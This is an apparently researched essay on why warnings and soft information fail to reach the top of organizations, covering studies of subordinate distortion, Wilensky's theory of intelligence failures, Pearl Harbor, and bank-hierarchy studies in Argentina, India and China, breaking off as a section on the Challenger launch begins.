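Subordinates who hope for promotion have more reason than others to look good. William Read studied industrial companies in 1962 and found that subordinates with stronger hopes of promotion communicated less accurately with their superiors. Athanassiades viewed distortion as a way for subordinates to pursue their goals. In a 1973 study of two occupational groups, he found more distortion among people with a stronger drive to rise and among those who felt insecure, and less among those with more autonomy in their work.

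Later results were weaker or went the other way. In the studies that Barndt reviewed, O'Reilly (1978) and Burchette and colleagues (1977), who studied four organizations, found only weak statistical support for a link with ambition and judged it to be of little importance. Gaines (1980) found the opposite of Read and Athanassiades. Hubbell (2000), in *Why Do Subordinates Lie To Their Superiors?*, attributed the conflict to measurement, because Gaines distinguished several kinds of message while the earlier researchers asked about distortion in general. In Hubbell's own earlier test, people she placed in a high-ambition condition tended to choose more truthful messages.

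The measurements may well differ, but a simpler reason to expect mixed results is that ambition can favor either hiding a fault or reporting it. Suppose that reporting a fault lowers a manager's reputation by 10 points, and being caught hiding it lowers it by 50. Hiding the fault is then better for the manager if the chance of getting caught is below 20 percent. If a more ambitious manager cares twice as much about both losses, the threshold is still 20 percent. Ambition would favor hiding the fault only if it also changed the odds, for example because the manager expects to be running another division by the time anyone finds out. Herbert Simon suggested in 1957 that subordinates will pass information up if the boss would get it anyway, or would be embarrassed in front of higher managers without it. Under those conditions, ambitious subordinates should be the quickest to report bad news.

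The evidence on trust is more consistent. All four studies that Barndt cites, from Read's to O'Reilly's, found that subordinates who trusted their superior communicated more openly or accurately. Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani (1986) found much the same when they surveyed more than 300 employees at eight ranks in a public utility. Employees who trusted their supervisors and found them supportive reported less distortion, while those who were unsure what their job required reported more. Hubbell notes that the study also found that subordinates withheld and distorted more when their superiors withheld information from them. One exception is *The Distortion of Upward Communication in Military Organizations*, a doctoral dissertation that tested four possible influences and found no conclusive evidence for any of them.

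Questionnaires can't show whether distrust of a supervisor comes before withholding bad news or after it. A supervisor who punishes bad news will lose subordinates' trust and hear less, but a subordinate who has been hiding a problem for months may also become uneasy about the supervisor.

Trust does not remove the preference for passing on good news. O'Reilly (1978) found that even trusting subordinates were less willing to send up unfavorable items, although the items were important. Suppose an executive should hear equal amounts of good and bad news, but subordinates pass on 70 percent of the good and 40 percent of the bad. Bad news then makes up 36 percent of what the executive hears. If greater trust adds 20 percentage points to both rates, the executive hears much more, but the share of bad news rises only to 40 percent. An executive who judges the company by the balance of good and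 bad news will still think it is in better shape than it is.

### Does another level of management make people bolder?

In *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015) tested two opposite predictions about what middle managers do when they have more superiors. The optimistic prediction comes from Sah and Stiglitz (1986), who modeled managers who share a goal and have imperfect judgment.

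Suppose each manager approves 80 percent of good ideas and 20 percent of bad ones. If two managers must approve an idea in turn, 64 percent of good ideas and 4 percent of bad ones get through. The company then rarely adopts a bad idea but often rejects a good one, so the lower manager, knowing that someone will check again, should be less strict. If the lower manager sends up 95 percent of good ideas and 50 percent of bad ones, the company adopts 76 percent of the good ideas and 10 percent of the bad ones. Out of a hundred of each, it makes 34 mistakes instead of 40. Sah and Stiglitz concluded that managers will send up more ideas when more superiors can recheck them. Similarly, a team leader can safely send up a doubtful warning if the workshop manager is competent to dismiss it.

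Psychologists expect the opposite because people fear that their superiors will criticize them for endorsing something that turns out to be wrong, and because people lose interest in passing things on if they have no control over what happens next.

Reitzig and Maciejovsky looked for the effect in a consumer goods company with about 50,000 employees. From 2006 to 2008, the company invited employees to submit ideas for improving its products and processes. A middle manager read each idea and decided whether it mattered locally, across the company, both or neither. Superiors saw only the ideas that the manager considered relevant across the company, and nobody rechecked those the manager considered irrelevant. After removing records that were incomplete or in languages other than English and German, they had 9,765 assessments.

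The researchers measured how hierarchical a business unit was by multiplying the number of subdivisions and subsidiaries in each layer by the layer's rank, counting from the bottom, and adding the results. A unit with two subdivisions above eight subsidiaries scores 2 × 2 + 8 × 1 = 12. They compared managers after adjusting for the type and length of the ideas, the size of the unit and characteristics of the people involved.

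Reitzig and Maciejovsky found that managers in more hierarchical units passed fewer ideas to their superiors. They estimate that adding one manager at a unit's second-highest level would reduce the number by roughly 10 percent, although they expect the figure to vary with the setting. Hierarchy had no visible effect when the same managers judged whether an idea was useful locally, a decision that didn't involve their superiors. This makes it less likely that managers in more hierarchical units were just harder to please.

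The comparison is weaker than the number of assessments suggests, because the company had only three main business units and every manager in a unit received the same hierarchy score. The calculation also adjusts for unit size, so almost any other difference between the units, such as what they sell, could be mistaken for an effect of hierarchy. Reitzig and Maciejovsky argue against several such explanations, but they can't rule them all out with only three units. Studies of banks can compare many more offices. It is also unclear whether withholding ideas hurt the company, since the managers may have held back mostly poor ones.

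The paper's laboratory experiment was designed to separate the causes. Sixty students each played a middle manager who judged ten ideas per round, five of them good. They could pay to learn an idea's exact quality but had enough money for only six. They then chose which ideas to send to a computer-simulated superior, who checked them again. In some rounds, there was another superior above that one. Everyone earned more when the organization made fewer mistakes.

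After twenty rounds, the rules changed for two of the three groups. One group now paid a 400-unit fine for each bad idea it sent up, to represent fear of criticism. The other paid 200 units for every idea, good or bad, to represent lack of control.

| Condition | Average number of ideas sent up, out of 10 | Estimated effect of a second superior |
|---|---|---|
| No extra cost | 5.68 | +0.1 |
| Fine for each bad idea | 5.43 | −0.1 |
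| Fee for every idea | 4.40 | −2.0 |

Without the fee, students sent up slightly more ideas when there was a second superior, as Sah and Stiglitz predict, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The predicted increase appeared in an earlier pilot with engineering and science students. With the fee, a second superior led students to send up about two fewer ideas out of ten. Reitzig and Maciejovsky conclude that lack of control matters far more than fear of criticism.

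That conclusion depends on how Reitzig and Maciejovsky represented powerlessness as a fee on every idea sent up and criticism as a fine on bad ones. A student who sent up five ideas that were certain to be good paid 1,000 units under the fee and nothing under the fine. Even for an idea with a 50% chance of being bad, the expected fine was 200 units, the same as the fee. The experiment therefore shows that a charge on everything discourages people more than a charge on avoidable mistakes, but not that real managers mind powerlessness more than criticism. The amounts were also chosen so that, when there was a second superior, students under either charge would earn more by sending up less, which means they were partly responding to the payments.

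The experiment is more informative about why the extra level hurt. The simulated superior in the middle paid the same fee and had good reason to forward nothing. A student who understood this could see that sending an idea up would cost money and achieve nothing. This can happen in a real company without a fee. A team leader who has seen the workshop manager drop the last four warnings has little reason to spend an afternoon writing a fifth. One person's filtering then reduces what the people below try to send.

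### Keeping quiet at work

Management researchers use the term "employee silence" for holding back ideas or concerns that could be useful to one's organization. The evidence that hierarchy itself causes silence is limited. Reitzig and Maciejovsky found few direct studies, and the two they considered most relevant were small. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin (2003) questioned 40 employees, who gave hierarchical structure as a reason for silence in 20 percent of the cases they mentioned. James Detert and Linda Treviño (2010) questioned 89 people, some of whom felt inhibited about speaking to superiors. Neither study could separate hierarchy from other explanations.

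Larger surveys measure whether employees think they may speak, not whether they do. ATD's *Bad News Gets Easier* cites data from the polling company Sirota showing that 65 percent of employees in about 2005 considered it acceptable to give their bosses bad news, up from 51 percent a decade earlier. More than a third of those surveyed between 2001 and 2005 still tended to believe that top management didn't encourage reports of important information, including bad news. Employees can report bad news despite that belief, and those who feel free to speak might still keep quiet because they expect nobody to act.

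## What did Wilensky blame for failures of organizational intelligence?

The American sociologist Harold Wilensky thought leaders would often lack information that their own organizations had, even if employees felt free to speak. In *Organizational Intelligence* (1967), he put most of the blame on ordinary features of large organizations, such as ranks, departments and secrecy rules, and argued that organizations can't do without them.

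Wilensky used "organizational intelligence" to mean gathering, interpreting and delivering the information an organization needs for its decisions. Accountants and lobbyists do this work as well as spies, and the book's cases come from industry, welfare and politics as well as international relations. Wilensky also set out the theory in an article within *Organizations*, an encyclopedia entry by Blau, Perrow and colleagues. Under the article's definition, a failure is an intelligence failure only if the relevant message was somewhere in the system and the intended receiver could have acted on it. If nobody at the elevator company had tested the springs in the cold, the chief executive's ignorance wouldn't be an intelligence failure.

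### Five causes

Hierarchy distorts information because bosses use the same reports to make decisions and to judge the people who write them. Subordinates also know things their bosses can't easily check. Wilensky's example was machinists who invented cutting tools that worked better than the prescribed ones and hid them, which gave the machinists more control over the pace of work.

Superiors have their own reasons not to listen. The saying that experts should be "on tap, not on top" protects managers' authority but makes experts' warnings easier to dismiss. Before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, American leaders discounted their specialists on East Asia, partly because of their junior positions and partly because the leaders thought the specialists had absorbed "the Oriental point of view".

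Wilensky expected the worst distortion in tall organizations with few places at the top. Ambitious managers there pass on only what helps their careers, while colleagues with no hope of promotion form cliques that withhold information to prevent change. If both groups withhold information, that may be another reason studies of ambition and distortion have produced mixed results.

Wilensky thought specialization might do even more damage than hierarchy. Departments compete, so each restricts information that could help the others, and experts who know one subject well may not know what the decision-maker needs. Dividing the work also divides responsibility. *Enemies of Intelligence* (2010), a blog post about the book's third chapter, gives the example of Korea in 1950, when nobody had the courage to tell President Truman and General MacArthur that they might be mistaken about China's strategy.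 But Wilensky also thought rivalry could be useful if the leader heard the opposing cases, as Franklin Roosevelt often arranged. That benefit disappears if the departments must first agree on a single view in committee.

Dividing an organization into departments can hide a warning even when nobody competes or lies. In *Implementing Change*, Zegart retells an example by Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond (2010) in which nine analysts each watch one type of terrorist group in one region. The table shows which of them see signs of increased activity.

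| Type of group | Region A | Region B | Region C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliated with al-Qaeda | Yes | Yes | No |
| Affiliated with Iran | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unaffiliated | Yes | No | No |

Three analysts report to each bureau chief, who alerts the agency's director if at least two of the analysts are concerned. The director warns the president if at least two of the three chiefs raise an alarm. If each bureau covers a region, only the chief for Region A raises an alarm, so the president hears nothing. If each bureau covers a type of group, two chiefs raise an alarm and the director warns the president. Neither arrangement is better in general, since swapping the rows and columns of the table would reverse the result.

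Wilensky also blamed centralization, even though bringing scattered information together in one central office seems the obvious remedy. A central office is far from the events it reports on, and it tends to produce agreed estimates that hide how much its experts disagree. Leaders may then trust an estimate because it looks unanimous. His example was the Bay of Pigs in 1961, when the CIA misjudged the prospects of a US-backed invasion of Cuba.

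Wilensky's evidence on centralization also included a 1954 study of accounting departments in seven companies with several factories each. The best arrangement depended on what managers wanted the figures for, but it generally put accountants in the factories, under the factory manager, while the head office's accounting department controlled their promotion. The accountants could then see what was going on in the factory, but their careers didn't depend on making it look good.

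Secrecy reduces the number of people who can find a mistake. It also keeps out people with unusual opinions, who are less likely to get security clearance. Leaders also tend to give secret information more weight than it deserves. In Operation Mincemeat, one of Wilensky's cases, the British deceived German intelligence during the Second World War by planting false military papers on a corpse. German officers could not openly ask outsiders whether the papers made sense.

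The last cause is doctrine, meaning fixed ideas about what counts as intelligence. Leaders who see intelligence as a collection of facts hire people to collect them but keep those people out of the policy discussions where the facts must be interpreted. Leaders also demand short-term predictions about events that nobody can predict well. The experts hedge, some of the predictions fail, and the leaders start to ignore warnings altogether. In an extreme case, Stalin's government condemned mathematical economics as bourgeois, which deprived its planners of technical advice they needed. McKee (2007), in *The Organizational Design of Intelligence Failures*, similarly argues that a theory formulated at the highest levels always guides which data people collect and how they evaluate them.

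### Why no reform removes them all

The book's central difficulty is that each of these causes is also useful. Specialization lets people master difficult subjects. Hierarchy motivates and controls them, centralization coordinates their work, and secrecy protects it from competitors. Even the demand for quick answers has a reason, since decisions have deadlines. *Wilensky on Organizational Intelligence 3* (2010), another post on the same blog, quotes Wilensky's conclusion that however far an organization restructures, "the basic sources of distortion remain in some degree".

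Suppose the elevator company removes its workshop managers so that warnings pass through one fewer level of management. With six subordinates per manager, the production director now has to hear from 36 team leaders instead of six workshop managers. Fewer people can soften a warning about springs, but the director has a sixth as much time to listen to each team leader.

A reform can also replace one cause with another. The congressional committee that investigated Pearl Harbor recommended complete integration of Army and Navy intelligence, and the United States went on to build large central agencies. But Wilensky pointed out that misleading intelligence still contributed to disastrous decisions about Cuba, the Dominican Republic and Vietnam. These failures show that central agencies don't guarantee good intelligence, but not that they made it worse, since nobody knows how the older arrangement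 would have performed. Richard Betts, a scholar of intelligence, later raised a similar objection to a 2005 commission's proposal for more centers that combine information from different agencies. According to the CIA's review of his book *Enemies of Intelligence*, he warned that such centers would reduce competition between analysts and create new barriers to sharing information.

Wilensky thought some reforms could help, such as removing ranks from a very tall hierarchy or having experts report to fewer bosses. But Wilensky expected alert executives to keep going around the official channels, a remedy with its own drawbacks.

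### Two explanations of Pearl Harbor

On 7 December 1941, Japanese aircraft made a surprise attack on the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii, killing about 2,400 Americans. US codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages under the code name Magic. Wilensky argued that subordinate officers saw and understood the warning signs, but that this intelligence did not reach the Army and Navy chiefs.

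Some of the record fits this account well. An intercepted message, later called the "bomb plot" message, showed unusual Japanese interest in the exact positions of ships in Pearl Harbor. Johnson recounts in *What Every Cryptologist Should Know about Pearl Harbor* that Laurance Safford, the Navy's senior codebreaker, drafted a blunt warning about a possible attack for Admiral Husband Kimmel, the fleet's commander. After a bitter fight among Navy departments in Washington, nobody sent it.

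The Central Intelligence Group's *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), a digest of the congressional committee's report, describes two failures to keep the military chiefs informed in the final hours before the attack. On the evening of 6 December, subordinates in Washington did not rush the first 13 parts of a 14-part Japanese message to General George Marshall and Admiral Harold Stark, the heads of the Army and Navy. The next morning, an officer could not reach Hawaii by Army radio and did not tell Marshall so.

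Secrecy made matters worse. The general in charge of the Army's intelligence branch never had permission to read Magic, although one of his subordinates delivered it to other people. The few officials who did receive it had only minutes with each message and had to interpret it from memory, without files.

Other warnings did get through. On the evening of 6 December, an intelligence officer showed General Walter Short, the Army commander in Hawaii, a transcript of a telephone call in which someone in Japan asked a Honolulu resident about aircraft, searchlights and ships. Short and the head of Army intelligence in Hawaii told the officer he was perhaps "too intelligence conscious". This fits Wilensky's point about superiors who don't listen, but nobody had blocked the message.

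Many of the other failures did not involve upward communication. Kimmel learned on four occasions that Japanese diplomats were destroying their codes but didn't tell Short, his fellow commander, who later testified that nothing else would have affected him more. Washington also withheld the bomb plot message from its subordinates in Hawaii.

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) offered a different explanation. In a passage quoted in CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor*, she argued that the United States had the relevant materials but failed to anticipate the attack "because of a plethora of irrelevant ones". Useful messages, or signals, competed with many misleading and irrelevant ones, which she called noise. Much of the noise concerned Europe, and there had already been three alerts in the Pacific in 1941. The important messages are easy to pick out after the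 attack, but none of the last-minute estimates before it listed Pearl Harbor as a target.

The two explanations overlap. Wohlstetter also described rivalry between departments and excessive secrecy, and Wilensky, who relied on Wohlstetter's research, listed noise and overload among the reasons a receiver may miss a message. The main difference is over what would have happened if every warning had reached the top. Wilensky's account implies that somebody there should have seen the danger, while Wohlstetter's implies that the chiefs would have had an even bigger pile of ambiguous messages.

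What people wrote before the attack can help separate the explanations. If blocked warnings were the main problem, the subordinates who saw the most evidence should have expected an attack on Hawaii more often than their superiors did. Safford's draft supports Wilensky here. But the congressional inquiry found that no high-ranking officer in Washington had recognized the significance of the bomb plot message, though such officers had access to it. Kimmel's intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, thought that Japan's aircraft carriers were moving south or staying at home, but he had not seen the bomb plot message, so his mistake is consistent with either explanation.

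Knowing how many similar messages concerned other places would also help. Suppose an officer puts the chance of an attack on Hawaii at 2 percent, and a message like the bomb plot message is five times as likely to appear if Japan is planning an attack there as if it is not. The officer should then raise the estimate to about 9 percent. If Japan asks the same questions about every American port regardless of its plans, the estimate should stay at 2 percent. Japan was also investigating naval installations in Seattle, San Diego, Panama and Manila, although its interest in the fleet at Pearl Harbor was unusually detailed.

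Even at 9 percent, a warning would probably have been a false alarm, but it might still have justified more air patrols. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) applied this kind of reasoning to Pearl Harbor in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* and concluded that it could have helped decision-makers, even though any particular attack was relatively unlikely, because the consequences were so severe. In their model, the Japanese fleet's radio silence was itself an informative signal, which people misinterpreted at the time.

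A more direct test would disguise the names and dates in the complete file of intercepts, give the file to analysts who don't recognize the case, and give other analysts only what the chiefs saw. If those with the full file identified the target much more often, blocked information would be the better explanation. Noise would be the better explanation if both groups missed the target.

A third possibility is that the Americans lacked the information they needed. The location of the Japanese carriers was in a naval code that, by Layton's account, the Americans did not break until February 1942. To the extent that the surprise depended on that missing information, it was not an intelligence failure by Wilensky's definition.

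On the available evidence, Wohlstetter better explains why hardly anyone named Hawaii as the target, while Wilensky better explains why the commanders there knew less than they could have. It is unclear how much difference the missing information would have made. The congressional committee doubted whether Kimmel and Short would have acted differently with it, given how little they did with the warnings they had.

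### Cases without rates

Wilensky mostly studied decisions that went wrong, which makes it hard to tell what caused them. Suppose a subordinate's warning went unheard before nine out of ten disasters. That would be evidence against the hierarchy only if unheard warnings were less common in years when nothing bad happened. *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (Wirtz, 2024) attributes to Betts the claim that accurate signals always exist somewhere in an organization before a significant failure. If so, an investigator who looks for an ignored warning after a disaster will always find one.

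The theory is also flexible enough to explain almost any failure. If scattered departments miss a threat, the organization was too specialized, and if a central office misses it, the organization was too centralized. Wilensky gave no rates showing which mistake is more common, and he acknowledged that research on the right balance had "barely begun".

Wilensky compared a few cases, including two decisions by President Kennedy and his advisers. They planned the Bay of Pigs invasion slowly and with attention to rank, and it failed. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, they had little time, ignored rank, and considered many more alternatives. Wilensky suggested that urgency improves intelligence because it forces leaders to bypass the usual channels. But by 1962 Kennedy also had the earlier failure to learn from, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of urgency.

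One example supports Wilensky's claim that leaders overvalue secret sources. On 5 December 1941, an American professor who relied on newspapers told an audience that Japan would probably attack that weekend, and that the attack would almost certainly include a raid on Hawaii. Northridge, who tells this story in *Pearl Harbor*, adds that speakers at a conference that same weekend, who also had open sources, generally agreed that war in the Pacific was unlikely. Wilensky recognized that single successes prove little, and proposed comparing all the good and bad predictions of newspaper columnists with those of senior intelligence staff.

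Later researchers have tested Wilensky's claims about hierarchy more directly than his other claims. Reitzig and Maciejovsky found that managers in more hierarchical units sent up fewer ideas, which is consistent with his prediction, and studies of banks have measured what happens to different kinds of information. Bendor and Hammond showed mathematically that the way an organization is divided into departments can determine whether a warning gets through, but they did not show how often this happens in practice. The evidence for Wilensky's claims about secrecy, doctrine and urgency still comes mainly from case histories.

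## Which kinds of information survive a longer chain of command?

Suppose a furniture maker asks a bank for a $10 million loan. The company's audited accounts show a 10 percent return on assets, meaning its yearly profit is a tenth of the value of everything it owns. The loan officer also visits the factory and comes away thinking the managers know their business, because they could explain every late delivery without looking anything up.

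A borrower's return on assets is hard information. Liberti and Petersen (2019) define hard information as quantitative information that is easy to store, can be sent impersonally, and has the same content no matter who collects it. A bank manager in another city who reads "10 percent" learns as much from it as the loan officer did. The officer's opinion of the borrower's managers is soft information, meaning judgment and context that are difficult to write down.

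Researchers can rarely compare what people at the bottom of an organization knew with what people at the top used. Bank files allow this comparison because they contain both the loan officer's findings and the final decision. Liberti and Mian (2008), in *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use*, studied the files of all 424 corporate clients of a large multinational bank in Argentina in 1998. The bank told its loan officers exactly what to report, so they couldn't leave items out, whereas participants in laboratory experiments on upward reporting could.

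Each file contained figures from the client's accounts and 18 grades, from 1 to 7, in which the loan officer assessed matters such as the professionalism of the management. Strictly soft information would leave no written trace, so Liberti and Mian studied these grades as the nearest substitute. They called the grades subjective information and the figures objective information. The bank had guidelines for grading, but a grade still loses some of its meaning when someone else reads it. Liberti and Mian (2006) explain in an earlier draft that the reader may have different qualities in mind, and that only the loan officer knows how good an "A" the company earned.

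### One bank, five levels of approval

Loan officers at the Argentine bank were the first level of approval and could approve some loans themselves. Other loans needed approval from someone one to four levels higher. Liberti and Mian calculated how much the approved credit rose with the grades and with the figures. The table converts their simplest estimates into percentages. It shows the difference in credit for a company that scored one standard deviation higher on either the grades or the figures and the same on the other.

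| | Approved at levels 1 and 2 | Approved at levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher grades from the loan officer | 51% more credit | 2% less credit |
| Better figures | 4% less credit | 123% more credit |

The two small negative numbers are effectively zero, so at the higher levels the loan officer's opinion had almost no influence beyond what the accounts already indicated. Oddly, at the lower levels the accounts added nothing to the officer's opinion. Liberti and Mian suggest that officers who expected to make the decision themselves, or to leave it to a close colleague, had already allowed for the accounts when they chose the grades.

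A manager at headquarters can have good reason to rely more on a company's accounts than the branch officer does, even though the accounts are no more accurate at headquarters. The best estimate of the company's quality weights each source by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error. Suppose a general expectation about companies and the accounts each have a precision of 1, while the officer's grade has a precision of 4 for the officer who gave it. The officer should give 4/6 of the weight to the grade and 1/6 to each of the other two. If the grade has a precision of only 1 for a manager who doesn't know the officer, the manager should give each source 1/3, which doubles the weight on the accounts.

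The bank sent its larger and riskier loans to higher levels, and accounts may be more informative about large companies, which could also explain the result. Liberti and Mian could address this because the bank's manual determined the level of approval before the loan officer began to investigate. Its rules used 19 characteristics, including the amount requested, the collateral, the credit history and the industry. When Liberti and Mian applied the rules by hand, they got the actual level for all 424 companies, so no one had sent a case higher based on their own judgment.

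Such rules have abrupt cutoffs. If requests above $20 million went one level higher, a company asking for $20.1 million would be much like one asking for $19.9 million, but a different person would decide. Liberti and Mian adjusted for the gradual influence of each characteristic, including its effect on how much the grades and figures mattered, so that their estimates relied mainly on the jumps at the cutoffs. They also compared companies that had the same loan officer, in case the best officers handled the loans that stayed at lower levels. The decline in reliance on grades at higher levels remained at least as large, and the increase in reliance on figures stayed about the same.

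This answers the objection well, but it makes the size of the shift uncertain because the calculation uses 132 adjustments for only 424 companies. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop in the influence of grades runs from about a sixth of the simple estimate to three times that estimate.

The drop was clear for grades of management and competitive position, which depend heavily on the officer's judgment. It was too small to distinguish from chance for matters that a manager could partly check in documents, such as whether other banks were lending to the company.

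### Distance and familiarity

The influence of the grades fell suddenly at the third of the five levels, apparently because of where the approvers worked. Second-level approvers always worked in the same branch as the loan officer, while those at the fourth and fifth levels never did. At the third level, 17 companies had an approver in the branch and 37 had one elsewhere. Liberti and Mian found that third-level approvers who worked elsewhere relied less on grades and more on figures than those in the branch, but with only 54 companies, the difference for grades could easily be due to chance.

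The study can't fully separate the effects of rank and distance because the two were so closely linked at this bank. But between the first two levels, passing a file to a superior down the hall did not noticeably reduce the influence of the loan officer's opinion. An extra level therefore need not reduce it if the people on both sides talk every day.

Long acquaintance may have a similar effect. The grades lost much less influence at higher levels if they came from officers with at least seven years at the bank, whom senior managers had probably dealt with more often. But this result is no longer statistically significant when officers are split at the median of six years.

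It isn't clear that the bank lost money by disregarding its officers' opinions. Liberti and Mian found no systematic difference in later defaults or profits between companies approved at high and low levels. Argentina's 2001 economic crisis makes this hard to interpret, because many companies that had been good risks in 1998 may have failed anyway. The files also include only companies that received credit, so they can't show whether distant managers wrongly rejected others.

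### Adding a manager to a branch

A reorganization in India provides better evidence on whether an extra level does harm. Skrastins and Vig (2019), in *How Organizational Hierarchy Affects Information Production*, studied a state-owned bank with roughly 2,000 branches from 1999 to 2006. A branch gained a level of management if its combined loans and deposits exceeded a fixed threshold over two years, and lost one if they fell below it. About 500 branches changed level.

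A branch that moved up got a more senior head, who could approve larger loans. Skrastins and Vig therefore looked only at loans to new individual customers below 500,000 rupees, or about $11,000, which even the most junior manager could approve. After the change, another manager higher up could overrule decisions on these loans.

Skrastins and Vig compared the change at reorganized branches with the change at other branches over the same period. If new lending fell by 3 percent at the first group and grew by 7 percent at the second, for example, the estimated effect would be a drop of about 10 percent. This method removes permanent differences between branches and changes that affect the whole bank. The actual estimates for small loans were:

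| Outcome | Effect of one more level |
|---|---|
| Total new lending | −9.9% |
| Number of new borrowers | −4.5% |
| Average loan size | −5.4% |
| Share of debt at least 60 days late within a year | +1.4 percentage points (average 4.2%) |
| Return on loans | −1.0 percentage point (average 7.0%) |
| Standard deviation of loan sizes | −9.5% |

The last row is a sign that loans had become more standardized. If two borrowers look identical on paper but an officer trusts only one, the officer can lend that one more. Someone with only the paperwork will lend both the same amount. More uniform loans therefore suggest that soft information had less influence, and the increase in late payments suggests that it had been useful.

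The reorganized branches weren't diverging from the others in the half year before the change. When Skrastins and Vig compared branches within the same district, the effects were smaller but still clear, with 0.9 percentage points more debt in arrears and returns 0.6 points lower.

Larger loans provide a useful check because decisions about them moved closer to the borrower. Before the change, the branch had to mail these applications to a regional or higher office, and assessment outside the branch took about two months instead of ten days. Once the branch could approve the loans itself, its chance of making one in a given quarter rose by 3.3 percentage points, about a fifth of the average, and the terms became less uniform. Within the branch, these gains did not make up for the losses on small loans. But the higher offices had fewer applications to read, and the bank as a whole became more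 profitable during the period, so the reorganization may still have been worthwhile.

Managers who have just gained the power to approve large loans may spend less time on small ones, which would make small loans more uniform and less profitable even if no information were lost. If the extra level caused the damage, removing it should also have repaired some of it, but Skrastins and Vig found no clear improvement on average in branches that lost a level. They attribute this to the difficulty of moving staff elsewhere. Removing a level did seem to help when another branch nearby was gaining one and could take on staff, although several of these estimates are only marginally significant.

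The extra level did less harm where corruption was common. Skrastins and Vig used a survey of how many people in each Indian state had paid a bribe for banking services, usually to get a loan. The share ranged from 1.2 percent in West Bengal to 39.2 percent in Bihar. They estimate that another level of management would increase the share of debt in arrears by about 2.7 percentage points in a state like West Bengal but reduce it by 0.8 points in one like Bihar. States differ in many other ways, so corruption may not be the whole reason. Still, it makes sense that officers' freedom to use personal judgment is worth less to a bank when some of them take bribes for loans, because a distant manager who ignores their glowing opinions then discards some dishonest assessments along with the honest ones.

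### Unused or never collected?

The furniture maker's good management could fail to influence a distant manager for two reasons. The loan officer might notice and report it, but the manager might disregard the grade. Or the officer, expecting the manager to disregard it, might spend twenty minutes at the factory instead of a day and give the management an average grade without finding out how good it was.

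Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) and Jeremy Stein (2002) developed theories of the second effect, in which people put less effort into learning things if someone else can overrule them. This effect is harder to detect than the first. If the officer knows about the managers, the person deciding can call and ask, but if the officer never looked, nobody in the bank knows. By Wilensky's definition this wouldn't be an intelligence failure, because the information was never in the system, and someone who compared the officer's report with what reached the top would find nothing missing.

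Both effects could produce the pattern in Argentina, since officers knew in advance who would decide. Liberti and Mian think it less likely that officers deliberately distorted their grades, because the grades still influenced decisions when the superior worked in the same branch. A bank could separate the two effects by choosing the approver only after the loan officer had finished the file. Officers would then have the same reason to investigate every company carefully, and any remaining difference would come from how approvers used the grades.

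A Chinese banking reform provides some evidence that loan officers' effort matters. In *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use*, Qian, Strahan and Yang (2015) studied a large state-owned bank before and after it made individual officers responsible for their credit ratings in 2002 and 2003. Previously, a group of officers produced each rating and none was personally accountable for it. After the reform, an officer signed each rating, and the bank could hold that officer liable if a loan based on an inaccurate rating went bad. A committee of senior branch officials still made the final decision.

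Ratings ran from 1 for the riskiest borrowers to 8 for the safest. The table shows the percentage of loans that borrowers repaid in full and on time. It leaves out the two lowest ratings, which the bank almost never gave before the reform.

| Rating | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57.7% | 72.8% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 80.3% |
| 5 | 49.3% | 86.1% |
| 6 | 46.7% | 92.2% |
| 7 | 56.1% | 95.2% |
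| 8 | 61.7% | 100% |

Before the reform, a borrower with a rating of 6 was less likely to repay on time than one with a 3. Afterward, repayment was better at each higher rating in the table. Officers also had an incentive to rate accurately, since those whose borrowers repaid more reliably were more likely to be promoted.

Qian and colleagues used interest rates to test whether officers had known just as much before the reform but left it out of the ratings. If the bank had used unwritten knowledge in its decisions, it should have charged risky borrowers more, so interest rates would have predicted who failed to repay. Rates hardly predicted this before the reform but clearly did afterward. This makes it unlikely that the bank had been making well-informed decisions and keeping poor records. But it doesn't rule out that individual officers knew which borrowers were risky and never told the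 committee, in which case the reform brought out existing knowledge instead of encouraging officers to collect more.

The reform also coincided with an economic boom and a large increase in lending, and the study has no comparison group of banks that didn't reform. Qian and colleagues found similar results after adjusting for local competition and for a borrower's previous loans. They also found that the predictive power of interest rates improved more in coastal provinces, where the bank's staff were better trained and promotion depended more on performance.

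Familiarity mattered in China, as it may have in Argentina. After the reform, ratings predicted repayment better and had more influence on interest rates when the loan officer and the branch head had worked together longer. The officer's experience and past performance made no clear difference to either outcome, which suggests that the benefit came from knowing the person who would read the rating. But the bank didn't assign these pairs at random, so the result is less secure than a comparison based on a rule.

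### Beyond banks

Evidence from other kinds of organization is less direct but points in a similar direction. *The transmission of control through organizational hierarchy* (Ouchi, 1978) reports that, in 215 departments, control over results survived the chain of command much better than control over behavior. A target of a hundred elevators a month means much the same to a director and a team leader. But how closely to supervise a new mechanic depends on the mechanic and the job, so a team leader can learn little about it from how the director supervises team leaders. This contrast resembles the one between hard and soft information, although Ouchi studied how managers control their subordinates, not how much of a report reaches the people above.

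Banks are a favorable setting for passing on judgments. Loan officers fill in the same form for every client, and the bank eventually finds out who repaid, so a manager can learn whose opinions to trust. The technician at the elevator company may send one serious warning in ten years, so nobody will have a record of earlier warnings to compare it with, and there may be no form with a place to mention the cold. On the other hand, a safety warning may get a manager's attention when a grade for professionalism would not. The exact percentages from Argentina and India are therefore a poor guide to other organizations, especially as both banks worked largely with paper files.

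The general preference for figures when deciding from a distance is more likely to carry over beyond lending, because anyone who has to decide from a stranger's report will find it easier to rely on something they could check. But the figures that reach the top aren't necessarily the ones that matter. The test temperatures at the elevator company were also hard information, and they never reached the chief executive.

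## What did the officials who approved the Challenger launch not know?

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised the US space agency NASA not to launch the shuttle Challenger the next morning because of the cold. Jesse Moore, the headquarters official with the final say, and Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program, both testified that they hadn't known about this advice. Challenger launched in freezing weather, and a rubber seal in one of the boosters failed. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.
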